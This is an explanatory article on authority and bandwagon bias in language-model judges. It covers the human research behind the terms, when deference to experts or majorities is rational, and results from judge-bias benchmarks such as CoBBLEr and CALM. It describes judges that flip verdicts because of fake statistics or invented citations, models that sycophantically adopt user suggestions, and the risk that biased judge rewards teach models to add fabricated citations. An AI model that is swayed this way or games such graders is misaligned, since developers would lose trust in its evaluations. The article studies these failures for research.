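# Authority and Bandwagon Bias in Language Models Used as Judges, and Their Possible Origin in Pretraining Text

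## What are language-model judges, and what are authority and bandwagon bias?

A language-model judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model that grades the output of other models, and sometimes its own. It takes a question with one or more answers and returns a score or a choice. Researchers and developers use these judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures are cheap, but they mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text and miss much of what makes an answer good.

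A judge's verdict can depend on things other than the answer. A judge may switch to answer A if the prompt includes a claim that most people prefer it (bandwagon bias) or that a professor endorses it (authority bias), even though A itself hasn't changed. Both terms come from research on people that predates language models by decades. One plausible explanation, though harder to test than it looks, is that models learn these biases from their training text, where writers often cite experts and appeal to popular opinion.

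### How a judge works

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes judging as a function. The inputs are the item to judge, the criteria, the type of evaluation and, optionally, a reference answer. The outputs are a result, an explanation, and feedback for improving the item. Many judges return only the result.

Two formats account for most of the work. In scoring, which the survey calls pointwise evaluation, the judge sees one answer at a time. Take the question of why the Moon has phases, and the answer "The Earth's shadow covers part of it." On a scale of 1 to 5 for accuracy a good judge should return a 1, perhaps with a note that the answer describes a lunar eclipse. In pairwise comparison the judge sees that answer next to another, "As the Moon orbits, we see more or less of its sunlit half," and should pick the second. (There is also a listwise format, in which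 the judge ranks a whole set of answers at once, as a search engine ranks pages.)

The formats sometimes give conflicting results. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then fail to prefer the first when comparing them directly. Pairwise verdicts can also be intransitive, meaning that a judge may prefer the first answer to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. So a verdict depends partly on the set-up, even when no mention of experts or majorities has been added.

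Scoring prompts are usually more detailed than the Moon example. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave their judges a scale from 0 to 5 in six bands, from "unacceptable" to "excellent", and counted an answer as accepted if it scored 4.0 or above. With this cutoff, a drop from 4.1 to 3.9 turns an acceptance into a rejection, so a bias that is small on average can still change decisions.

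Language-model judges are most visibly used in benchmarks. In MT-Bench, for instance, a judge grades answers in conversation, many of them to open-ended questions with no single correct answer. Developers also use judges to filter training data, dropping examples that score below a cutoff. They also use a judge's score as the reward during training, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Justice or Prejudice?* that LLM judges were already used both in benchmarks and as a source of training rewards. Companies have since put judges into everyday products too. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe judges that moderate content and decide whether a draft goes back for another revision.

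The same bias would do different damage depending on how the judge is used. On a benchmark, a judge that gives extra credit for citations ranks models that cite more too highly. When it filters data, it lets through weak examples that happen to include references. The bias is probably most harmful when the judge's scores are used as a reward, because training then pushes the new model to attach citations to its answers, whether real or invented.

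### How models acquire their behaviour

A judge's bias may come from pretraining text or from later training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions. All later training is called post-training. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests with suitable responses, and preference training, which shifts the model toward responses that people or other models preferred when comparing several. Some models, usually called reasoning models, are also trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Nearly every judge in use has gone through post-training.

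Models could pick up human biases during pretraining or later training. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) note that people wrote the training text, as well as the instructions and feedback used in later training. They conclude that human biases likely enter through training, but they don't identify which part is responsible.

### The two biases

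Authority bias is giving an answer more credit, regardless of its merit, because an expert, an institution or a citation is attached to it. Bandwagon bias is doing the same because a majority supposedly favours the answer. The added words that name the expert, source or majority are called the cue. Because the cue doesn't change the answer's substance, a change in the judge's verdict when the cue is added can help reveal bias.

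The table below shows one invented judging prompt in three versions. In both of the altered versions the cue supports the wrong answer.

| Version | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | Question: Why does the Moon have phases? Answer A: The Earth's shadow covers part of it. Answer B: As the Moon orbits, we see more or less of its sunlit half. Which answer is better? Reply with A or B. |
| With a majority claim | Question: Why does the Moon have phases? Answer A: The Earth's shadow covers part of it. Answer B: As the Moon orbits, we see more or less of its sunlit half. *In a survey, 85% of readers preferred Answer A.* Which answer is better? Reply with A or B. |
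| With an expert endorsement | Question: Why does the Moon have phases? Answer A: The Earth's shadow covers part of it. Answer B: As the Moon orbits, we see more or less of its sunlit half. *A professor of astronomy recommends Answer A.* Which answer is better? Reply with A or B. |

A judge that picks B in the first version but A in the second shows bandwagon bias on this item. A judge that picks B in the first version but A in the third shows authority bias. When the cue is good evidence, deferring to it may not be a mistake.

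Ye and colleagues, who catalogue twelve biases of LLM judges, use similar cues. They illustrate most of the biases with the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. For bandwagon bias, the judge's instructions include the statement that 90% believe the answer with this claim is better. For authority bias, the same wrong answer cites a nonexistent book on decimal comparison, with a page number. Because the first cue is in the instructions and the second is in the answer, any difference in how a judge responds to them may be partly due to placement.

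Several other biases can produce similar errors. Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular position, such as first. Length bias, which Ye and colleagues call verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer answer even when it is less clear or less accurate. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Anchoring pulls a new score toward an earlier score in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues found this in seven of the eight models they tested, even though they had drawn the earlier scores at random. Sycophancy is agreement with a claim because the user made it, so "I think A is right" tests for sycophancy, while "Professor Lee thinks A is right" tests for authority bias.

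These categories of bias can overlap. Ye and colleagues list it as a separate bias when a judge behaves differently because an answer carries a well-known model's name, such as GPT-4, instead of an anonymous label. But a famous name is hard to distinguish from an authority cue.

All of these are called cognitive biases, a term that may suggest more about a model's inner workings than it should. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) uses the standard definition from psychology: a systematic pattern of deviation from a norm, or from rationality, in judgment. This definition describes behaviour, which is also what Malberg and colleagues tested. They looked for 30 such biases in 20 models, using pairs of prompts that differ in the element that should trigger the bias, and measured the difference between the two answers. Kapetanovic and colleagues use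 the term "functional analogs" of human biases. A model need not feel social pressure or respect professors to show these biases, and it could fail the same test as a person for entirely different reasons.

### The human research behind the names

The classic account of the bandwagon effect in economics is Leibenstein (1950), *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand*, which used the term for the extra demand a product enjoys because other people are also buying it. Leibenstein distinguished this from functional demand, which comes from the qualities of the product itself, and the same distinction applies to a judge's verdict. Gisser, McClure and colleagues (2009), in *Some Anomalies Arising from Bandwagons that Impart Upward Sloping Segments*, a critique of later economic models, quote Leibenstein's list of motives, which includes wanting to be fashionable,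 to conform with those one wishes to associate with, and to appear to be "one of the boys". These motives apply less well to a judge, because a shopper who has them gains something by joining the crowd and need not believe that the crowd is right. In research on judges, the term has come to mean preferring an option simply because the majority does.

By 1955, psychologists had been running experiments that resemble the current tests of LLM judges. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, describes the usual procedure. Students gave their opinions on various matters, then gave them again later, after hearing what authorities or large groups of their peers thought. The experimenter had often made up this consensus. Many students moved toward the view of the experts or the majority. In related studies, people's ratings of a literary passage rose or fell with the name of its supposed author.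 Asch distrusted these results because the effect came too easily. He suspected that the students had not changed their minds and were only giving the answers they thought a good subject should give. A model that switches its verdict when the prompt mentions a majority may likewise be treating the mention as a hint about the answer the prompt's writer wants.

Asch's own experiment used a question with an obvious answer. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one, who answered near the end, were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People matching such lines alone go wrong less than 1% of the time, but under pressure from the group, 123 students chose the majority's wrong line in 36.8% of their selections. About a quarter never gave in.

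One opponent had almost no effect on the students' answers, two raised the error rate to 13.6%, and three raised it to 31.8%. Larger groups, up to fifteen, added little. A single ally who gave correct answers cut the errors to a quarter. When Asch interviewed the students afterwards, some who had yielded said they had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others had gone along to avoid spoiling the results, or to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves. The first reason is fairly similar to a judge model treating a majority claim as evidence. The other reasons depend on having to disagree with people in the same room, which a model reading a survey figure does not have to do.

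The most famous experiment on authority is less like judging. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for a supposed study of memory at Yale. Each was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a machine with 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the other man was an accomplice who pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon after stopped answering. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter used four fixed replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Twenty-six of the 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts. Fourteen Yale students who read a description of the experiment had predicted, on average, that 1.2% would.

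That figure comes from one of many versions of the experiment. In a later version, the participant sat in the same room as the man receiving the shocks, and obedience fell to 40%, according to an article in Scientific American. A more important limitation is that Milgram measured whether people follow orders, not whether they believe what an authority tells them. Many participants carried on while plainly thinking it wrong. An LLM judge that gives an answer a higher score because a professor likes it is not following an order. The experiment shows how much a person's standing can affect behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how much standing affects judgments about what is true.

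The work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini is a closer match for that. *The Science of Persuasion*, from his consulting firm Influence at Work, currently lists seven shortcuts that lead people to agree to things, including authority and social proof. Authority is the habit of following experts on the assumption that they know more. In an interview for W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part five* (2007), Cialdini described a hospital ward where stroke patients neglected the exercises that their physical therapists had set. After the therapists hung their diplomas and certificates on the walls, compliance rose by 34%. As far as the account goes, the exercises stayed the same and only the patients' knowledge of who was recommending them changed. An expert cue makes very nearly the same change in a judging prompt.

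Social proof is the corresponding habit of following crowds, in which people judge what is correct partly by finding out what others think is correct. In W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (2007), Cialdini gives the example of hotel bathroom cards that ask guests to reuse their towels. A card stating that most guests who had stayed in the room reused theirs worked much better than the usual appeals to the environment. The laugh track, which Cialdini discusses in *Influence* (first published in 1984), is an even closer parallel. Canned laughter leads audiences to rate the same material as funnier, and some evidence suggests that it helps poor jokes most. Cialdini thought it reasonable to consult the crowd, because what many people do is usually right, but foolish to respond in the same way to laughter that everyone knows is fake.

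## When is it an error for a judge to defer to an expert or a majority?

A cue, unlike canned laughter, may reflect the opinion of a real expert or audience. Whether a judge is wrong to defer to it depends on how strong the cue is as evidence and on what the developer wanted the judge for.

### Testimony as evidence

Much of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes from other people's say-so, which philosophers call testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls it indispensable. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that people trust testimony because they have seen it match the facts. Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* reads him as saying that they learn this much as they learn that fire causes smoke. A language model could in principle pick up the same regularity from text. Other philosophers think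 that a bare assertion gives the listener some reason to believe it even without such experience. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers on both sides accept testimony as an important source of knowledge.

How much testimony is worth depends on who gives it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, and says it matters whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. He asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, the number of other experts who agree, credentials and ratings, signs of bias or interest, and past track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. The typical authority cue, such as "a professor of astronomy recommends Answer A", supplies only a credential. The philosopher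 Mizrahi adds that an expert's judgment counts as evidence only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right.

A majority can deserve trust even when none of its members is an expert. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows (for odd sizes, which avoid ties). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) likens the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

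Take 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, so the probability is

Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.979

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. One such voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three about 65%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the result reverses, and the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

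Real crowds often break the independence condition. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may all have seen the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that people in courtrooms and on many expert panels normally share the same evidence. A larger group then can't be more accurate than that evidence allows. If 85% of readers prefer the answer that explains the Moon's phases by the Earth's shadow, they probably share a misconception, and another thousand readers would mostly repeat it.

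### How far a cue should move a judge

Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable change of mind. In its odds form it reads

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue if one answer is better, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is. Say a judge is 70% confident that answer A is better, or odds of 7 to 3, and then reads that most people prefer B. If such a report is three times as likely when B is better as when A is, the odds on A fall to 7 to 9, or about 44%, and the judge should now choose B even though neither answer has changed.

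Suppose instead that an experimenter tossed a coin to decide which answer to report as the majority's choice. The report is then equally likely whichever answer is better, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge's confidence in A should stay at 70%. The table shows the same calculation for judges who start out less or more sure.

| Confidence in A before the cue | After a cue with ratio 1 | After a cue with ratio 3 for B | After a cue with ratio 10 for B |
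|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 29% | 11% |
| 70% | 70% | 44% | 19% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 91% |

A judge that has already worked out the answer should therefore keep its verdict even when it sees an expert or majority opinion that would rightly lead an unsure judge to change its verdict.

In practice, nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio of a sentence in a prompt. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule as a standard for whether a change of answer is warranted, without assuming that models calculate this way. *BASIL* (2025) applies a similar standard to separate sycophancy from rational updating. Its measures need no answer key because they compare a model's change of belief with the change that Bayesian consistency would require.

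### Why deferring can still be a fault

The most obvious reason for a judge to resist a cue is that it may be made up, as it usually is in tests of judges. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) added what they call "a fake statistic" to the prompt, such as that 85% believe one system is better. The book on decimals in Ye and colleagues' test also didn't exist.

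The experimenter knows that such a cue is worthless, but the judge may not. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be assessed by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By this test, a judge that believes a plausible survey is less at fault than its score suggests. It should still allow for the possibility that the survey was made up. Suppose that genuine reports favour the better answer 75% of the time, which gives the ratio of 3 used above, and that half of all reports are random inventions. The ratio drops to about 1.7, and the judge that began at 70% falls only to 58% and keeps its verdict. The judge should be even more wary of a claim inside the answer it is grading, because whoever wrote the answer may gain from a high score. Interests can also distort honest work. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in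 which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

A citation to a real study is a harder case. Readers can look the study up, so a judge that gives credit for it isn't necessarily biased, particularly if the grading criteria ask for sources. But the credit should depend on whether the study supports the claim, and a judge with no search tool can often only guess. A fair test would compare the credit a judge gives for citing a relevant study, an irrelevant one and one that doesn't exist. Models also don't always make the checks they can. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that six models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Some endorsed the source even after flagging the fabrication in their reasoning.

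Deference is also a fault if the developer asked for an independent assessment. Koo and colleagues include this in their definition of bandwagon bias, which contrasts the crowd's influence with evaluators' "own independent judgments". If accuracy were the only goal, a judge would have no reason to ignore good evidence from others. But independence matters to people who combine the judge's opinion with other opinions. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén defends thinking for oneself as an ideal for experts. Dellsén's reason, given elsewhere, is that it makes expert consensus more reliable for everyone who depends on it. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, disputes Dellsén's proof but agrees that independence makes a mistaken consensus less likely.

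In the Bayesian example, a judge's deference can lead a developer to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the developer wants to combine the judge's opinion with a survey that favours B by a likelihood ratio of 3. If the judge hasn't seen the survey and reports 70% for A, the combined figure is 44%. If the judge has seen the survey, it already reports 44%, and a developer who doesn't know this and adds the survey again gets 21%.

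This reason applies differently to a preference task, where the reference answer is whatever people preferred. An accurate report of the majority's preference nearly determines that answer, so a judge that follows it will score well. On some matters of taste, there may be no further fact for the majority to get right or wrong. Following an accurate report is sound reasoning, but a developer who already has the survey doesn't need the judge. The developer needs it to grade new answers that nobody has surveyed, and following the report doesn't show whether it can.

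A judge can also count the same opinion twice within a single prompt. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio for the guru's opinion by a second ratio, which is the probability that the follower agrees with the guru when the claim is true divided by the probability that the follower agrees when it is false. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the agreement adds nothing. Someone who copies the guru 80% of the time also adds nothing if the rate is the same for true and false claims. If a prompt says that a professor recommends answer A and that 85% of the professor's students agree, the students' agreement may add very little evidence.

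According to *Belief dependence* (2019), if one could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief counts for no more than the belief of one of them alone. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers who choose carefully whom to follow are a difficult case for the principle, because their number is some evidence that the person they chose is reliable, even if they never examine the claim itself. Goldman also allows that agreement counts for more when people have heard an expert's reasons and looked for flaws before accepting them. A judge rarely learns how a majority formed its view, so it should discount the size of the majority without ignoring it.

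Finally, testimony adds little when the judge can check the answer. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains this with a causal chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore an indirect sign that good arguments exist. For someone who already has the arguments and understands them fully, the sign is redundant:

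P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

A judge can compare 3.11 with 3.8 in one step, so its verdict should not depend on how many people support an answer or on a book about decimals. Yudkowsky accepts that in practice authority always carries some weight, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out.

The reverse applies when the judge can't follow a proof. Yudkowsky's equation holds only for a listener with the skill to process the argument, and to anyone else a technical proof is impressive noise. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes trying to settle such a question for oneself as extremely unpromising for a novice, since the experts' training gives them a significant edge. If a mathematician in the right field has checked the proof, a judge that can't check it should give the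 mathematician's check a good deal of weight. But a judge may wrongly think it has followed the proof. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point about people, saying that popular cranks do well because their audiences overestimate how much of the technical argument they understand.

### What a rational judge would do

A rational judge would respond to the size of a majority, though a percentage alone tells it less than one might think. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows that under Condorcet's assumptions the likelihood ratio is

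(p / (1 − p))^m

where p is each voter's probability of being right and m is the number of votes for the winning side minus the number against. With p at 60%, each extra vote in the margin multiplies the odds by 1.5. A margin of just three independent voters gives a ratio of about 3.4, enough to change the verdict of the judge that began at 70%. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The narrow result is slightly stronger evidence, because its margin is 14.

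This assumes that the judge knows how competent the voters are, which it usually doesn't. Romeijn and Atkinson show in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* that when competence is unknown, the total number of voters matters as well as the margin. For example, a vote of 507 to 493 suggests that the voters were hardly better than chance.

List also drops the assumption that voters are equally good at recognising both options. For example, readers might choose the longer answer 80% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. If 51% of a thousand such readers chose the longer answer, that would be strong evidence against it, since it would have won about 800 votes if it were better. A rational judge would therefore consider how many people voted, whether they voted independently and what they tend to favour. It would not treat 55% and 95% of the same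 large survey as equivalent, but the stated size of a majority has made little difference to the judges that researchers have tested.

A judge deciding whether to defer to an expert should consider the expert's field and track record. Goldman defines expertise in a domain as a large body of true beliefs about it and the skill to apply them to new questions. An astronomer's endorsement should therefore count for more on the Moon's phases than on a contract. Shapira and colleagues found roughly appropriate behaviour in four frontier models, which adopted a source's wrong answer more often as its stated accuracy rose. The same models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which is harder to justify as a response to evidence.

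A model can identify the better source without using that information to choose between sources. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed, then swapped the sources' past accuracy records. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and the swap changed its choices by 100 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. The models also differed in how much their choices depended on whether the reports came from separate evidence. This shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one.

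Any cue should influence a judge less as the judge becomes able to check the answer. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the dispute, 11 of the 13 models chose correctly at least 96% of the time. But this was an easy test, because reading a trusted record is much easier than checking an argument.

None of these criteria determines exactly how much a judge should defer, and Shapira and colleagues leave open where the boundary lies in ordinary cases. But the criteria do allow comparisons between a judge's responses to stronger and weaker cues on the same item, or to the same cue on items it can and can't check. Counting how often a judge resists cues would not distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a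 more credible source, including cases where it was correct, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

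## How are these biases measured?

In most tests of authority and bandwagon bias, the tester asks the judge for a verdict, adds a cue that leaves the content of the answers unchanged, asks again and compares the two verdicts. A changed verdict may be due to the cue or to chance, since many models answer a little differently each time.

Ye and colleagues write this design as a formula. A judging prompt consists of instructions I, a question Q and two answers, R₁ and R₂. The judge's first verdict is

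y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂)

The cue is a modification, g, of either the instructions or one of the answers. The second verdict is therefore one of these:

ŷ = LLM(g(I), Q, R₁, R₂), with the cue in the instructions

ŷ = LLM(I, Q, R₁, g(R₂)), with the cue in an answer

In the Moon example, the instructions contained the claims about the readers and the professor. A tester could instead end the answer about Earth's shadow with a reference to an invented astronomy textbook.

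### Where to put the cue

A judge might go along with a majority claim in the instructions partly because post-training teaches models to take instructions seriously. That reason doesn't apply to a cue in an answer, such as a reference, but the cue makes the answer longer and may fit what the judge is supposed to reward. The prompt in Ye and colleagues' tests lists "depth" and "level of detail" among the criteria, so a judge that gives extra credit for a reference may be applying those criteria.

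Researchers can distinguish deference to a cue from confusion caused by the extra text if they test both cues that support the right answer and cues that support the wrong one. When the cue supports the wrong answer, deference and confusion both lower the judge's accuracy. When it supports the right answer, deference raises accuracy but confusion still lowers it.

Which answer the cue supports also limits how many verdicts can change. Suppose a judge always follows the cue. If the cue always supports the answer the judge first rejected, every verdict changes and the robustness rate is 0%. If the tester picks the answer at random, the cue agrees with about half of the original verdicts, so those stay the same and the robustness rate is about 50%.

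### Counting how often a judge follows the majority

Koo and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of bandwagon bias in judges, as part of a benchmark called CoBBLEr. They had 16 models answer 50 questions, half from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and half from a set that requires several steps of reasoning. The same models then judged 5,250 pairs of answers, each pair twice. The prompt called the answers "System Star" and "System Square", gave a reference answer and asked which system's response was more coherent. For the bandwagon test, the prompt also included the sentence "85% of people believe that System Star is better", or the same claim about System Square.

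A pair counted as biased if the judge chose the majority's supposed favourite both times. A judge that tossed a coin would do this on ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs, so Koo and colleagues give 25% as the chance level. They are probably wrong to also treat it as roughly what an unbiased judge would score. In a matching study of people, they moved the sentence about the majority from one answer to the other between the two showings. With this swap, someone who ignores the sentence and picks the same answer both times agrees with it exactly once, so scores 0%.

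GPT-4's score of 0.0 suggests that the models' test worked the same way. If the sentence had kept favoring the same answer, a judge that ignored it would have agreed with it on about half of the pairs. A score below chance therefore doesn't show a bias against majorities, but it doesn't rule one out, because a judge that always opposed the majority would also score zero.

The table shows some of the results. The column for the irrelevant sentence comes from a separate test, in which the prompt included a remark, for example, that System Star likes to eat apples and oranges.

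| Judge | Followed "85% of people" | Followed "0% of people" | Followed an irrelevant sentence | Valid replies in the 85% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 99% |
| Cohere | 0.82 | 0.0 | 0.14 | 82% |
| InstructGPT | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Vicuna (13 billion parameters) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 97% |
| OLMo (7 billion) | 0.83 | not tested | 0.46 | 42% |
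| Llama (65 billion) | 0.0 | not tested | 0.01 | 3% |
| People | 0.47 | not tested | 0.35 | not reported |

Ten of the 16 models scored above 0.70. The human judges were crowd workers who each judged 15 pairs twice. They followed the majority on almost half of the pairs, which was still much less often than Vicuna, a small open model that Koo and colleagues chose for the comparison.

The other columns show that similar scores can have different causes. ChatGPT and Vicuna followed the 85% claim about equally often. But when the sentence said that 0% of people preferred an answer, ChatGPT stopped choosing that answer, while Vicuna still chose it almost as often. Koo and colleagues suggest that Vicuna attended only to the phrase about people believing that a system was better. But in the test with an irrelevant sentence, Vicuna favoured the answer whose author liked fruit nearly as often as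 the one that most people supposedly preferred, so it may simply have picked whichever system the extra sentence named. Vicuna's 0.81 is therefore poor evidence of bandwagon bias, while ChatGPT's 0.86 is much better evidence. Even people scored 0.35 with the irrelevant sentence, so part of their 0.47 may not be due to the majority.

A low score can also come from a judge that can't do the task. The 65-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.0, just like GPT-4, but only 3% of its replies named a winner in a usable form. Koo and colleagues excluded invalid replies, and a pair counts only if both of its replies are valid. If the valid replies were scattered at random, only about five of the 5,250 pairs would have counted. Llama's score is therefore almost no evidence of how it responds to majorities. OLMo's score of 0.83 is also less certain than it looks, because only 42% of its replies were valid.

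Invalid replies can produce a misleading trend. As Llama 2 grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters, its score fell from 0.42 to 0.28 to 0.04, but its average share of valid replies across the tests also fell, from 98% to 86% to 54%. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily show that larger models resist majorities better. The researchers think some of these models struggled because they had not gone through instruction tuning, or because the prompt's format didn't suit them.

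Position bias can also make the results hard to interpret. Without any cue, a model called Baize chose whichever answer came last on 95% of pairs. When a claim about the majority's preference was added, it followed the majority on 82%. Baize had hardly any preference between the answers themselves, so this result is weak evidence of how a majority claim would affect a judge that had compared them properly.

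### Allowing for a judge's own randomness

A judge may change its verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed. Ye and colleagues measured this directly in CALM, their 2024 framework for testing judges. They ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the choice of each word partly random. For each pair of answers they collected a first verdict y, a repeat verdict y′ with no cue, and a verdict ŷ with the cue. For a set of n pairs, they defined

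robustness rate = (number of pairs with y = ŷ) / n

consistency rate = (number of pairs with y = y′) / n

The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge is asked again without it. If a judge has a robustness rate of 85% and a consistency rate of 86%, the cue has had very little effect.

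The researchers tested each bias on 150 pairs of answers, drawn from datasets of preferred and rejected answers on subjects that included code, role-play and common misconceptions. For bandwagon bias, the prompt ended by saying that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people believed one assistant was better. For authority bias, GPT-4-Turbo invented a source that suited the question, and the researchers added it to an answer in brackets. The source could be a web address, a book with an author and page number, or a quotation. The quotation format credited the answer to a real and very famous politician or scientist, supposedly speaking in an interview, but added no new quoted words.

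Subtracting the robustness rate from the consistency rate gives a rough estimate of how many extra verdicts the cue changed. For GPT-4-Turbo, the difference is 0.856 − 0.846 = 0.010 with fake citations, or one verdict in a hundred, and 0.856 − 0.638 = 0.218 with majority claims. The table gives the results for all six judges. Its last column is from another of Ye and colleagues' tests, in which the prompt mentioned that one assistant loved eating pasta.

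| Judge | Consistency rate | Extra changes: fake citation | Extra changes: majority claim | Extra changes: irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.906 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.193 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.856 | 0.010 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.925 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| GLM-4 | 0.884 | 0.088 | 0.194 | 0.070 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.915 | 0.050 | 0.305 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2 | 0.904 | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.119 |

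Claude 3.5 was the most affected by majority claims, although it was otherwise among the most stable judges. An irrelevant remark about pasta barely changed its verdicts, so the content of the majority claim must have mattered. For GPT-4o, the pasta remark changed as many verdicts as the majority claim did, so there is no clear sign that the majority's opinion influenced it. The pasta remark is a less suitable control for fake citations, because it was in the instructions. A better control would be an equally long but irrelevant note in brackets at the end of the answer.

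Small differences in the table mean little. With 150 pairs, a robustness rate near 0.85 has a 95% margin of error of about ±6 percentage points. Averaging over the three kinds of citation narrows this, but probably not by much if the same pairs are used for each kind. The consistency rates come from a larger set of 439 pairs, so subtracting one rate from the other compares results on different items. Claude 3.5's 0.050 for fake citations could easily be due to chance, but its 0.305 for majority claims is too large to be explained that way.

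The two examples in Ye and colleagues' paper show why single cases are poor evidence. In one, GPT-3.5-Turbo compares two answers about world poverty and prefers answer A. After the testers add an invented web address to answer B, it prefers B and praises B's World Bank statistics, which were already there before the change. The web address may have drawn the judge's attention to them, or the judge may have switched even without it, as it did on roughly one pair in ten.

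In the other example, GPT-4-Turbo compares two descriptions of fresh bread and chooses A, which the researchers consider correct. After reading that 70% of people prefer B, it switches to B and mentions the "general consensus" in its explanation. However, the printed explanation for its first verdict swaps the two answers. The judge praises A for mentioning butter and the aroma in the kitchen, which only B does, and criticises B for a disclaimer that appears in A, so it seems to have preferred B's text from the start.

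Subtraction also has a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. Suppose a judge chooses answer A with probability p when there is no cue and with probability q when there is one, and that its verdicts are independent. Two verdicts without the cue match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A verdict without the cue matches one with the cue with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The difference between them is

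(2p − 1)(p − q)

The cue's actual effect is p − q, but the formula multiplies it by 2p − 1, which measures how far the judge was from being undecided. If the cue lowers the probability of choosing A from 90% to 50%, the formula gives 0.32 instead of 0.40. If the judge was exactly undecided, the formula gives zero even if the cue then determines every verdict. If the cue supports the answer the judge already favoured, the result is negative and cancels some of the effect on other pairs. Collecting many verdicts with and without the cue, and comparing how often the judge chooses each answer, would avoid these errors but require more queries.

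### What made a difference in CALM

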